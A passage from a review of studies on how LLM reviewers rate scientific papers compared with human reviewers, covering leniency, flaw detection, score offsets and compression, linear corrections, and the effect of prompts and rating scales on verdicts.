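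None of the five systems showed a significant difference for either kind of flaw. The only significant difference on any measure was that DeepReview ordered flaws slightly better in accepted papers. Phan and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers apply much the same standard to every paper, whatever its quality.

The evidence on whether criticism changes with a paper's quality differs between systems. For critical flaws, Reviewer2's difference between accepted and rejected papers was larger than the human one, but it wasn't statistically significant because the system's scores varied about twice as much from paper to paper. Judging by the spread of the scores, each system's margin of error is roughly four to six percentage points, about the size of the human difference. Reviewer2 may therefore respond to quality as much as people do. TreeReview and CycleReviewer probably don't, since they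 found a larger share of the critical flaws in accepted papers than in rejected ones.

A reviewer who found every flaw in the two invented papers would score the same on both, because each paper has three critical flaws and three minor ones. A missing comparison, ablation or dataset calls for new experiments, so it counts as critical, just as training on the test data does. The line between critical and minor is also uncertain. When 15 experienced researchers checked Gemini's labels on a sample of 25 papers, the kappa for severity was only 0.33.

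### A good review need not be a harsh one

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* measured the quality of reviews separately from the ratings they contained. GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout reviewed 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, 21 accepted and 29 rejected, in the versions the human reviewers had seen. GPT-5 then graded all the human and LLM reviews for understanding, coverage, evidence, constructiveness and conciseness, and gave each an overall score from 1 to 7. For every reviewer and every criterion, the average scores for reviews of accepted and rejected papers differed by at most 0.37 points.

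This adds little evidence that LLM criticism ignores the quality of the paper, because GPT-5 was told to grade the review and not the paper, and a careful case for rejection deserves as high a grade as a careful case for acceptance. Human reviews also got nearly equal overall scores, 3.5 for accepted papers and 3.6 for rejected ones, even though human ratings of the papers differed by 1.53 points between the two groups. The human reviews in *PRISM* likewise showed no significant difference in depth or constructiveness.

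The models' own ratings of the papers are more informative. GPT-5 rated accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, but the difference was 0.09 for Qwen and −0.03 for Llama. Qwen's ratings gave almost no indication of which papers ICLR had accepted, even though GPT-5 scored the quality of its reviews at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 for human reviews. GPT-5 may have been too generous to other models' writing, and it gave its own reviews 6.7. Still, a venue that chose a reviewer by these quality scores could pick one whose ratings barely distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

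### What the criticism is about

Reviewers can also differ in which faults they look for. In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared expert and LLM reviews of 676 papers that ICLR rejected between 2021 and 2024. They took the experts' main points from the area chairs' meta-reviews and added details from the individual reviews, so the expert points emphasize what mattered for the decision. A model labeled each strength and weakness by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by whether it concerned validity, novelty, clarity or impact.

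Experts and models both wrote mostly about technical validity, but the eight off-the-shelf models did so more heavily and seldom criticized a lack of novelty. DeepSeek-R1 often agreed with the experts that a paper was original (F1 score of 0.66) but rarely agreed with them that a paper lacked novelty (0.12). Its F1 score for validity as a weakness was 0.95. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that humans commented on novelty far more often than GPT-4 did. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* also found that LLMs complained more about missing baseline comparisons, while humans complained more about computing costs.

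Shin and colleagues found that the number of points varied from paper to paper for experts but barely changed for the models. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its template had spaces for three strengths and three weaknesses, and the Llama models averaged 3.17 and 3.15 points. The main sample also contained only rejected papers, so it cannot show whether the models would have criticized accepted papers less.

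It does show that one model can match experts' criticisms better than another and still recommend rejection less often. Every paper had been rejected, and the prompt asked for a critical review, but GPT-4o recommended rejecting only 27.9% of them and OpenAI's o1 only 3.4%. Yet the weaknesses o1 listed matched the experts' slightly better, with an F1 of 0.388 compared with 0.354 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rejection rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

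### Why sound comments may not lead to sound verdicts

Developers train chat models to be polite and helpful, which may make the models less likely to condemn a paper. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, 47 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews contained phrases of praise such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 21 of Qwen's, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of the 192 human reviews. None of these studies compared a model before and after this training, so this explanation for the tone is untested. It also accounts for leniency better than for failure to distinguish strong papers from weak ones, and it does not explain why the OpenAI and Claude models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* gave oral papers lower median ratings than humans did.

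Another possibility is that models fail to weigh major faults against minor ones, though partial tests suggest they have some sense of severity. GPT-5 raised 46% of the human concerns that another model had classed as essential, but only 12% of the minor ones. In *PRISM*, all five systems scored about 0.97 out of 1 for putting critical flaws first, as did the humans. That test is lenient, though, because a review that opens with a minor flaw and has critical ones in second and fourth place still scores 0.864.

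A review can also put a fault first without letting it decide the verdict. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews, so a decisive fault could easily get lost among the others. Overemphasis on minor issues was also a problem in AAAI's 2026 trial. Because comments and rejection rates did not match, Shin and colleagues suggest that models may turn a list of points into a decision differently from experts. They did not test this directly by changing the severity of one fault while keeping everything else the same.

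The claim that the models judge novelty poorly is better supported, at least as a description of their reviews, but whether this causes bad verdicts is untested. Shin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on expert reviews, and its overall mix of topics became much closer to the experts'. But its agreement with them on individual papers fell from an F1 of 0.348 to 0.306. It had apparently learned how often experts raise each topic, but not which papers to raise it for. The rejection rates cover only the off-the-shelf models, so they do not show whether this training improved the verdicts.

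High scores for novelty assessment in *PRISM* also do not show that criticism changes with the quality of the paper. SEA scored highest, at 0.854 compared with 0.802 for humans, but 83% of its comments on novelty were favorable, compared with 62% of the human ones. Praise for originality is easier to support, because an objection needs a specific earlier paper that contains the same idea. DeepReview searches the literature before writing, and only 41% of its comments on novelty were favorable, but its novelty scores did not differ significantly between accepted and rejected papers.

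Finally, an LLM reviewer usually sees one paper at a time, while human reviewers can compare it with others they have read for the same conference. Such comparisons matter because papers at a selective conference are partly competing for acceptance. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* gave its models score statistics from ICLR 2024, yet GPT-5's ratings averaged 6.8 and the other two models' 7.9, while the human average was 4.3. The statistics alone were evidently not enough to bring the models' ratings close to human ones, but they also don't show a model what a typical submission looks like. Studies of accept-or-reject verdicts have tested the effect of comparison more directly by adding reference papers to the prompt.

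## Accept-or-reject verdicts compared with editorial decisions

ChatGPT accepted 79.8% of papers when Niu and colleagues tested it on computer security papers in 2023, a figure often cited to show that LLM reviewers are lenient. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, by contrast, Hamroun (2026) found that newer models asked for major revision or rejection in three quarters of their reviews of articles that leading journals had already published. Both figures depend heavily on which papers the models read and how the researchers counted the verdicts.

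### ChatGPT and the security papers

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, accepted 1,243 papers and rejected 315. About half of the 1,558 papers had appeared at the four leading security conferences, and the rest were the preprints that stood in for rejected submissions. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 50.6% of all the papers.

ChatGPT accepted 80.0% of the conference papers and 79.6% of the preprints, so its verdict gave practically no information about which group a paper came from. This was a bigger problem than accepting too many papers. The difference between the two acceptance rates has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so ChatGPT may have had a slight ability to tell the groups apart, but not a useful one.

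Niu and colleagues also ran the test with nothing but the abstracts.

| Text given to ChatGPT | Usable verdicts | Accepted overall | Conference papers accepted | Preprints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 1,558 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Abstract only | 1,675 | 86.1% | 90.2% | 81.7% |

Given only abstracts, ChatGPT was more lenient overall but better at telling the groups apart. The 8.5-point gap between conference papers and preprints is far too large to be due to chance. A reviewer would normally judge papers better after reading them in full, so the way ChatGPT received the full papers was probably part of the problem. GPT-3.5 could process only about 4,000 tokens at once, so the researchers had to split each paper into chunks, while an abstract fits in one piece. The full-paper run also failed more often, giving no usable answer for 430 of the 1,988 papers, compared with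 313 in the abstract run.

It isn't clear that the preprints deserved rejection either. Niu and colleagues built their pool of stand-ins from 3,518 old unpublished preprints, 423 first drafts of papers that went to lower-ranked conferences, and 43 early drafts of papers that one of the four conferences later accepted. Some of these drafts may already have been good enough for the four conferences, so accepting one was not necessarily a mistake.

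Still, a much simpler program separated the two groups with about 91% accuracy. It turns each paper into a list of numbers and learned from thousands of labeled examples which lists belong to conference papers. ChatGPT had no examples, so the comparison favored the program. The result also doesn't show that the program detected quality, because it could have relied on topics that were popular in different years or on publication details that the researchers failed to remove. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that real submissions resemble each other more, which would make the task harder. But the text did contain clues that separated the groups, and ChatGPT didn't use them when it had the full papers.

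The sample's equal mix of accepted and rejected papers also inflates ChatGPT's agreement with the committees. The four conferences accept about 20% of submissions. If ChatGPT judged a real pool of submissions as it judged this sample, it would accept four times as many papers as the committees and agree with them on about 32% of submissions instead of 50.6%.

The 79.8% therefore comes from one early model that read papers in pieces. Later work provides evidence on leniency in models that can read a whole paper, and on submissions that a conference actually rejected.

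### Why 479 of 500 rejected papers passed

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5, to rate papers. Their sample included 991 papers from ICLR 2023: 500 rejected papers, 300 posters, 100 papers from a higher tier and all 91 from the highest. GPT-5-mini rated 479 of the 500 rejected papers 5.0 or higher. The researchers concluded that a conference relying on its ratings would have found 95.8% of the rejected papers acceptable.

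The cut-off of 5.0 came from the human ratings of accepted papers. It was based on the lowest score that at least 95% of the papers in each tier exceeded, which was 5.0 for posters, 6.0 for the middle tier and 6.5 for the top one. Nearly every poster passes a cut-off chosen this way, but the method doesn't account for how many rejected papers also pass.

Quite a few rejected papers would have reached 5.0 on the human ratings too. According to Paper Copilot, the average human ratings of rejected ICLR 2023 papers had a mean of 4.63 and a standard deviation of 0.96, and the highest was 7.20. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about 35% of rejected papers, or some 175 out of 500, were at or above 5.0. GPT-5-mini's 96% should therefore be compared with about 35% rather than zero.

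A second difficulty is that Zhu and colleagues counted a paper as acceptable when GPT-5-mini rated it 5. ICLR 2023 allowed only the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the prompt defined 5 as "Marginally Below Threshold", so a 5 was a recommendation to reject the paper narrowly. A cutoff of 5.0 is reasonable for an average of several human ratings, because one reviewer may have given a 3 and two a 6, but a single rating of 5 is not ambiguous in that way.

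This correction lowers the figure but doesn't remove the skew. About 15% of the 991 papers, or roughly 150, received a 5. Even if all of these were rejected papers, about 330 of the 500 rejected papers would still have a 6 or an 8. GPT-5-mini therefore put between two thirds and 96% of the rejected papers on the accepting side of its scale. Applying the same cutoff of 5.5 to the human averages, the bell-curve estimate is that about 18% of rejected papers and 92% of posters pass.

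The human averages have an advantage because the area chairs read those ratings before deciding. An average of several opinions is also steadier than a single rating. Neither advantage is likely to explain a gap this wide.

At the 5.0 cut-off, GPT-5-mini also barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. It accepted 98% of the posters and 96% of the rejected papers, for a balanced accuracy of 51%. Its ratings were a little more informative higher up the scale, but a cut-off of 5.0 discards that information. Of the 91 papers in the top tier, 62 (68%) received an 8, compared with about 48% of all the others.

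Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini inflates the ratings of weak papers and is better calibrated on strong ones. For papers with a human average of 3.5, its rating was higher in 98% of cases, by 2.48 points on average. For those with a human average of 7.5, its ratings were 0.34 points lower on average. Some of this pattern would appear with any reviewer who gives nearly every paper a 5, 6 or 8, because those ratings can't be far below a weak paper's average or far above a strong paper's. But GPT-5-mini also gave high ratings to many borderline papers. Of the 168 with a human average of about 6, it gave 95 an 8, a clear acceptance.

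GPT-5-mini may have seen the reviews of these papers in training. The researchers asked it whether it had seen each paper before and discarded the reviews where it said yes, but this is a weak safeguard because a model may not be able to tell. Remembering the reviews would more likely have helped GPT-5-mini than hurt it, though, so it is an unlikely explanation for the poor result.

### Reference papers and a tougher instruction

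GPT-5-mini was this lenient even though Zhu and colleagues gave it six reference papers to compare each submission with, one for each rating that ICLR allowed. They picked only reference papers on which all the human reviewers had agreed. They told the model to be critical and to give a rating only if the submission was better than the reference paper at that level. They then repeated the ICLR reviews without the references, and again with an instruction to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee and assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed.

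| GPT-5-mini's rating | No reference papers | With reference papers | Tough evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (reject) | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 (marginally below threshold) | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 6 (marginally above threshold) | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 (accept) | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| 6 or higher | 97% | 82% | 80% |
| Mean rating | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Giving GPT-5-mini six well-chosen reference papers for comparison reduced the share of papers for which it recommended at least marginal acceptance from 97% to 82%. ICLR had accepted just under half of this sample, so the model was still far too lenient even with the comparisons. LLM reviewers may be lenient partly because they usually see one paper at a time.

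The tough instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's mean rating by a whole point compared with the reference papers, but it barely changed the share of papers rated 6 or higher, because most of the 8s became 6s. The model therefore recommended few more rejections.

How lenient the tough evaluator looks therefore depends almost entirely on the cut-off score. It accepts 80% of the papers with a cut-off of 6 and 7% with a cut-off of 8. With reference papers and a cut-off of 8, GPT-5-mini would accept 50%, almost exactly the share that ICLR accepted, though not necessarily the same papers. The percentages combine submissions that ICLR accepted with ones it rejected, so they can't show whether either instruction made the model better at distinguishing between them.

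### When the number of acceptances is limited

Having the model pick the best papers from a group can get around the problem of leniency. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, did this with all 290 submissions to WASA 2024, a conference on wireless computing systems. Agents running on GPT-4o each read a batch of papers, compared them, scored them from 0 to 100 and forwarded the best to other agents, which acted as chairs and made the final selection. A full run took about two and a half hours and cost about $104.

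Over five runs, the overlap between the agents' selection and the papers WASA had accepted ranged from 26.3% to 50.9%, with a mean of 38.6%. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that LLMs are not ready to replace human reviewers. Because the agents had to choose among papers, the overlap measures only their agreement with WASA's decisions and can't be used to judge whether GPT-4o accepts too many papers.

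Even as a measure of agreement, an overlap of 38.6% means little unless we know how much overlap chance would produce. A system that accepts 40% of submissions at random will, on average, accept 40% of the papers that the committee accepted. Li and colleagues gave no such baseline, but their figures allow a guess. All ten overlaps they report, two for each run, correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 114. If WASA accepted 114 papers, its acceptance rate was 39%. If the agents accepted about as many, random selection would have given an overlap of about 38.6%.

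The first stage looks no better. The agents' shortlists contained 59.6% of the accepted papers on average. In the example that explains the system, each agent shortlists two out of three papers, and at that rate a random shortlist would contain 67% of the accepted papers on average.

The system's design may explain much of this. GPT-4o answered a fixed list of questions using passages that a search tool retrieved from the whole batch, rather than reading each paper from start to finish. In a separate test, the researchers asked about one paper's research background while varying how much of its text was available. With only the title, the model described a different paper from the same batch, about recognizing names in Chinese text. With the full paper, its answer was essentially the same as with the title and abstract alone.

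This was one question about one paper, but it fits the results for the security papers, where ChatGPT did no better with the full text than with the abstract. In both cases the model was given the whole paper but worked from only pieces of it. A verdict that rests mainly on the abstract will also favor authors who promote their work well. When Li and colleagues added exaggerated claims to the abstract and conclusion of one paper, its average score over five runs rose from 85.8 to 88.4.

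A finance study shows that scores can be high and bunched together but still somewhat informative. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from the main finance meetings of 2024, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. The average overall score was 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. A cut-off of 75 would have accepted nearly all the papers, but only 18 of the 276 in the main analysis (6.5%) were published in one of the three journals.

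Within that narrow band, a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to appear in a top journal, an increase equal to 44% of the average rate. Because there were so few published papers, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 5.5 points. The journals published all of these papers after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the outcomes. When asked about the outcomes, the model usually replied that it didn't know them.

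GPT-4o scored four qualities separately. Its scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. Lu and colleagues point out that this is awkward, because editors in the field describe most submissions as correct and say that decisions often depend on importance. When the model was given a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance, its scores for originality and significance still did not predict publication, and its overall score stopped predicting it.

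GPT-5 showed a similar split. Its significance score had a positive estimated effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the one for correctness. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5's judgments of significance are uninformative.

Publication within two years is also a rough stand-in for an editor's verdict, since an unpublished paper may still have been under review or been submitted elsewhere. Every paper had also already passed a selection committee, which makes the remaining differences harder to detect. The finance results are still the best evidence here that a lenient reviewer can be informative. An editor could use a ranking like GPT-4o's and ignore how high the scores are, provided that small differences between them were stable enough to rely on.

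### Published articles sent back for revision

Hamroun tested LLMs on papers that journals had already accepted. The sample was 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals in general science, the life sciences and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current LLMs, two proprietary and two open-weight, each reviewed every article under a blinded protocol. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection.

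The models differed widely around that average. The most lenient gave such a verdict to 35 of the 200 articles (17.5%), and the harshest gave it to all 200. The other two must account for the remaining 370 harsh verdicts out of a possible 400, so each gave one to at least 85% of the articles. The most lenient model was therefore an outlier, and the other three called for substantial changes to nearly every article.

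Those harsh verdicts were not necessarily errors. At many journals, major revision is an ordinary first-round outcome and keeps the paper under consideration. Some conferences have a similar option. At CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, reviewers could recommend "Revise and Resubmit", which CHI 2023's *Quick look at how to interpret your reviews* (2022) lists as meeting the threshold for the next round. Many of the 200 articles probably received a similar verdict before publication. The figure of 75.6% combines major revision with rejection, so it does not show how many of the verdicts would have allowed a paper to be revised and reviewed again.

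However, the models were reading the published articles, after the authors had answered their reviewers and the editors had accepted the changes. A reviewer who asks for major revision at that stage is asking for more than the journal required. Major revision is a normal first response to an unrevised manuscript, but that is a weaker defense of the models when the articles had already been revised.

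A new human reviewer might have wanted more as well. In the NeurIPS experiments, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Those committees had a limited number of places, so their rejection rate can't serve as a benchmark for a journal, but it suggests that new reviewers would have objected to many of the 200 articles. Nobody can say how far 75.6% is above the human rate until human experts review the same published versions without knowing where they appeared.

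Some conclusions don't depend on that missing control. The right rate of major revision for these articles can't be both 17.5% and 100%, so at least one of those rates is wrong. An editor also learns nothing from a model that objects to every article, even if each objection is defensible, because the editor knows the verdict in advance. ChatGPT has the same fault, since it accepted 80% of both groups.

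The second half of the study gives another reason for doubt. Hamroun inserted one methodological or statistical flaw into each manuscript, suited to its field, and checked whether the models noticed. Detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5% across models. Models can evidently demand major changes to sound articles and still overlook a serious flaw. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models, with a spread of about 50 percentage points among three leading models that searched for planted errors with the same prompt.

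Hamroun describes the two halves as low specificity and low sensitivity, treating a flaw as the thing to detect. For verdicts, the terms are used the other way round, and the first half of the study measures only sensitivity. If accepting or asking for minor revision counts as approval, sensitivity averaged 24.4% and ranged from 0% to 82.5% across models. The study doesn't measure specificity in that sense, because it includes no articles that the journals rejected. The planted flaws don't measure it either, because a reviewer can notice a flaw and still recommend acceptance.

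### What the direction of the skew depends on

The choice of papers limits which kind of skew a study can find. If a study uses only published articles, the model can disagree with the editors only by being too harsh. Shin and colleagues used papers that ICLR had rejected, so they could find only excessive leniency, which they did. Neither kind of sample can show whether a model favors one verdict regardless of the paper.

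The review form may also affect how lenient a model appears. ChatGPT had to accept or reject, GPT-5-mini could give a 6, just above the acceptance threshold, and the models that read journal articles could ask for major revision. A reviewer that thinks nearly every paper is promising but needs work would probably accept on the first form, give a 6 on the second and ask for major revision on the third. Researchers would then call it lenient in the first two cases and harsh in the third, even though its opinion of the papers was the same. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies gave one model the same papers on different forms. It is consistent with the behavior of GPT-5-mini, which moved most papers to a 6, the mildest form of acceptance, when told to be a tough evaluator.

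Changing the instructions or the cut-off for acceptance can greatly change how many papers a model accepts. On one set of ICLR papers, GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate could be 97% or 7%, depending on which of the three prompts it received and whether a 6 or an 8 counted as acceptance. The model can fairly be called lenient under the prompts and scale that Zhu and colleagues used, but leniency isn't a fixed property of the model.

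A paper's subject probably matters less. In general machine learning, reinforcement learning and applications, more than half of GPT-5-mini's ratings were within about a point of the human average. It overrated papers more often in theory, optimization and the social aspects of machine learning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models can assess experimental results more easily than subtle proofs or questions of values, but they did not test this.

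The clearest evidence is that verdicts depend on the model used, because Hamroun's four LLMs reviewed the same 200 articles under one protocol and their verdicts differed by more than 80 percentage points. It is unclear whether newer models are stricter. The lenient results come from 2023 and 2025 and the harsh ones from 2026, but the later study also used different papers and a different set of verdicts, and one of its current models was lenient. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the finance papers has fewer confounding differences, but its result is mixed. GPT-5 gave every paper a lower score for correctness, by an average of 1.74 points out of 10, and was also stricter on originality and significance, yet its average overall score was the same as GPT-4o's.

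An editor therefore can't use a figure such as 79.8% or 75.6% to predict how another LLM reviewer will behave. To find out whether a particular model tends to accept or reject papers, a venue would have to run it with the venue's own form and instructions on past accepted and rejected submissions, in the versions reviewers first saw.

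## Ratings compared with human ratings

A rating distinguishes a paper that narrowly misses acceptance from a hopeless one, while a reject decision treats them the same. An editor can also correct ratings if the model's errors follow a simple pattern, such as rating every paper too high by the same amount or using too little of the scale. These corrections can't fix ratings that put the papers in the wrong order.

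### Which errors a correction can remove

Suppose human reviewers give five papers average ratings of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and three LLM reviewers rate the same papers. All the numbers are invented.

| Paper | Human average | Model with a constant offset | Model with score compression | Model with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
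| D | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Rating gap | | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error in either direction | | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The model with a constant offset is two points too generous on every paper. Subtracting 2 recovers the human ratings exactly.

To correct the compressed ratings, an editor can stretch them by tripling each one's distance from 5. The 4 then becomes a 2 and the 6 becomes an 8, so the ratings of papers A and E are right again. But papers B, C and D all got a 5, so they stay tied however much the editor stretches the ratings. Stretching also magnifies noise, since a chance difference of one point becomes three.

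The last model uses the same five numbers as the human reviewers, so its average and spread match theirs exactly. But its ratings have no correlation with theirs, and shifting or stretching the ratings would not correct the order of the papers. Its average error is also larger than the 1.6 points that would result from giving every paper a 5.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a linear correction for LLM judges in general. The corrected score is α + β × the model's score, where α shifts the scores up or down and β widens or narrows their spread. The method estimates both numbers from items that people have already scored, and it gives a range of plausible values for each new score. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, used a variant that gives the model's ratings the same average and spread as the human ones. Its β is the standard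 deviation of the human ratings divided by that of the model's ratings. They used it to look for differences between research areas that remain after the correction.

If the model orders papers poorly, matching the spread of the human ratings can produce a larger error than giving every paper the average human rating. Matching the spread leaves a mean squared error of 2(1 − r) times the variance of the human ratings, where r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. With a correlation of 0.4, the error is 1.2 times the variance, while giving every paper the average leaves an error equal to the variance. The β that minimizes the squared error is r times the β that matches the spread, and it leaves an error of 0.84 times the variance in this example. It keeps most papers near the middle of the scale, because a model that orders papers poorly gives little reason for extreme ratings.

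### How the sample changes the average gap

The compressed model in the table has a rating gap of zero even though it overrates the weakest paper by two points and underrates the strongest by two. A study that used only papers A and B would report a gap of +1.5 for this model, and one that used only D and E would report −1.5.

The same thing happens with real ratings. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Qwen3-VL gave accepted papers an average of 7.95 and rejected ones 7.86, while the human averages were 5.18 and 3.65. The model therefore rated accepted papers 2.8 points higher than humans did, and rejected papers 4.2 points higher. Across the whole sample, in which 42% of papers were accepted, the average difference was 3.6 points. If three quarters had been accepted, it would have been about 3.1 without any change in how the model rated papers.

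Researchers often group papers by human rating to see whether a model overrates the weak ones. Qin and colleagues did this with 7,083 papers from ICLR 2024 and four models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four overrated the lowest group, papers with an average human rating of about 4 or less, by 2.40 to 3.22 points. They overrated the middle group by 1.19 to 1.73 points. Some models overrated the highest group and others underrated it.

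Qin and colleagues point out that the sorting itself produces part of this pattern. Some papers end up in the lowest group because their few reviewers happened to be harsh, and any new reviewer would tend to rate those papers higher. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reduced this problem by sorting papers by one human review and comparing the LLM reviews with the remaining human ones. The fully LLM-generated reviews still had much higher scores in every group, so sorting can't explain all of the overrating. Besides this offset, the reviews showed score compression, with scores that barely rose from the weakest papers to the strongest.

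### Twelve models on 898 papers

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, from May 2026, is the widest comparison of the gaps between model and human ratings. Twelve models from five companies rated 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models rated papers higher than the human reviewers did. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was above the human average by 1.50 points at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS 2022. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was below it by 0.45 points at ICLR 2023 and 0.54 at ICLR 2025, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was below it at all three conferences.

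The share of papers that each model rated 8 or higher shows how differently the models used the scale.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 30% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 47% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.3% | 1% | 0% |

Llama gave nearly every paper an 8 or higher, so the gap between its ratings and the human ratings depends mostly on how highly the human reviewers rated the papers in each sample. Half the papers in the NeurIPS sample were accepted, compared with three quarters in the ICLR 2025 sample, which may partly explain why Llama's gap was larger at NeurIPS.

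The mix of papers may also be part of why GPT-5.4 seems harsh. Orals and spotlights made up half of the ICLR 2025 sample, but they are rare among submissions overall. A model that seldom gives high ratings will underrate these papers even if it is about right on others. In a sample with the usual proportion of rejected papers and posters, the gap between GPT-5.4's ratings and human ratings might be closer to zero.

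A model with a small average gap can still disagree with human reviewers about individual papers. At ICLR 2025, several models had small average gaps in neuroscience and in AI safety and fairness, but most models' ratings of individual papers in these areas ranged from about 2 points below the human average to 4 points above it.

The offset also varies by subject, so one correction for a whole conference will leave errors. After Qin and colleagues matched each model's overall average and spread to the human ratings, all four models still rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points too low and papers on the social and ethical aspects of AI too high. Relative to human reviewers, the models also rated papers with long titles 0.74 to 0.91 points higher than papers with short ones, after adjustments for other features of the papers. The study doesn't show whether the titles themselves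 influenced the models, because a title also reflects what the paper is about.

### Confidence and the subjects of criticism

Most models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* rated their confidence 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale than the human reviewers rated theirs, and the two Qwen models were more than a point higher in some samples. Models that gave papers low ratings could still be overconfident.

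The confidence scores that models report carry little information, so an editor has little reason to trust a model more when its score is high. Qin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 ten different prompts, and the correlation between its confidence and that of the human reviewers was never higher than 0.05. Almost all the fully LLM-generated reviews in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* had a confidence score of 4.

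The models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also criticized different things than human reviewers did. Nearly all of them devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity, by 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15.0 for GPT-5.4. All twelve complained less about writing quality. Several put more emphasis on reproducibility, by 13.1 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 11.2 for Llama, often because they asked for missing code or data.

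These are shares of all criticisms, so a model that asks for code in every review will have a lower share for clarity even if it mentions clarity as often as a person would. The difference could still affect how models rank papers, because a human reviewer who struggles through a badly written paper may lower its rating, while a model can process the same text without trouble. The benchmark did not test whether a paper's clarity affected the models' ratings.

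### Three leading models at ICLR 2026

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (August 2026) compared three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 300 topic-matched papers from ICLR 2026. Each model reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no web access. The last two columns of the table give p-values, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups really got the same ratings.

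| Reviewer | Median: rejected | Median: poster | Median: oral | p: accepted vs. rejected | p: poster vs. oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | <0.001 | 0.376 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | <0.001 | 0.256 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.809 |
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Gemini's medians were two points higher than the other models' in every group, but rose by the same amount from rejected papers to posters. Its ratings were significantly higher than the human ratings in all three groups. It also gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, while GPT-5.4 and Claude gave none of them an 8.

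GPT-5.4 and Claude rated orals lower than the human reviewers did, but their ratings of rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from the reviewers' ratings. GPT-5.4 may therefore have seemed harsh in the twelve-model benchmark partly because the ICLR 2025 sample contained so many top papers. This comparison is only suggestive because the years and rating scales differed.

None of the models separated orals from posters. The rating scale probably made this harder, because the models had to choose an even number from 0 to 10 and never chose 0 or 10. A model might have had to give a 6 to both a poster and an oral paper it judged slightly better. The human ratings are averages of several reviews, so they can fall between these numbers.

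The small p-values show that the models' ratings contain some information about acceptance, but they do not measure how often an editor who relied on those ratings would be wrong. *Style over Substance?* reported an AUROC of 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also on ICLR 2026 papers, which suggests that a leading model can separate accepted papers from the rest moderately well.

### Lenient open-weight models

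*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, December 2025) reported much worse results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The study covered 28,033 papers from conferences held between 2017 and 2023, mostly ICLR and NeurIPS. Five models rated the papers from their abstracts, and nine rated them from the full text. The correlation with human ratings was about 0.15 at best, and it was practically zero for Llama-3.3-70B working from abstracts.

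The full-text ratings averaged between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, depending on the model. Akella and colleagues describe them as 3 to 5 points too high, but that can't be right for the average paper. A model's ratings can't be too high on average by more than its mean absolute error, which ranged from 2.1 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 3.4 for Llama. Most of the models still rated papers far too high.

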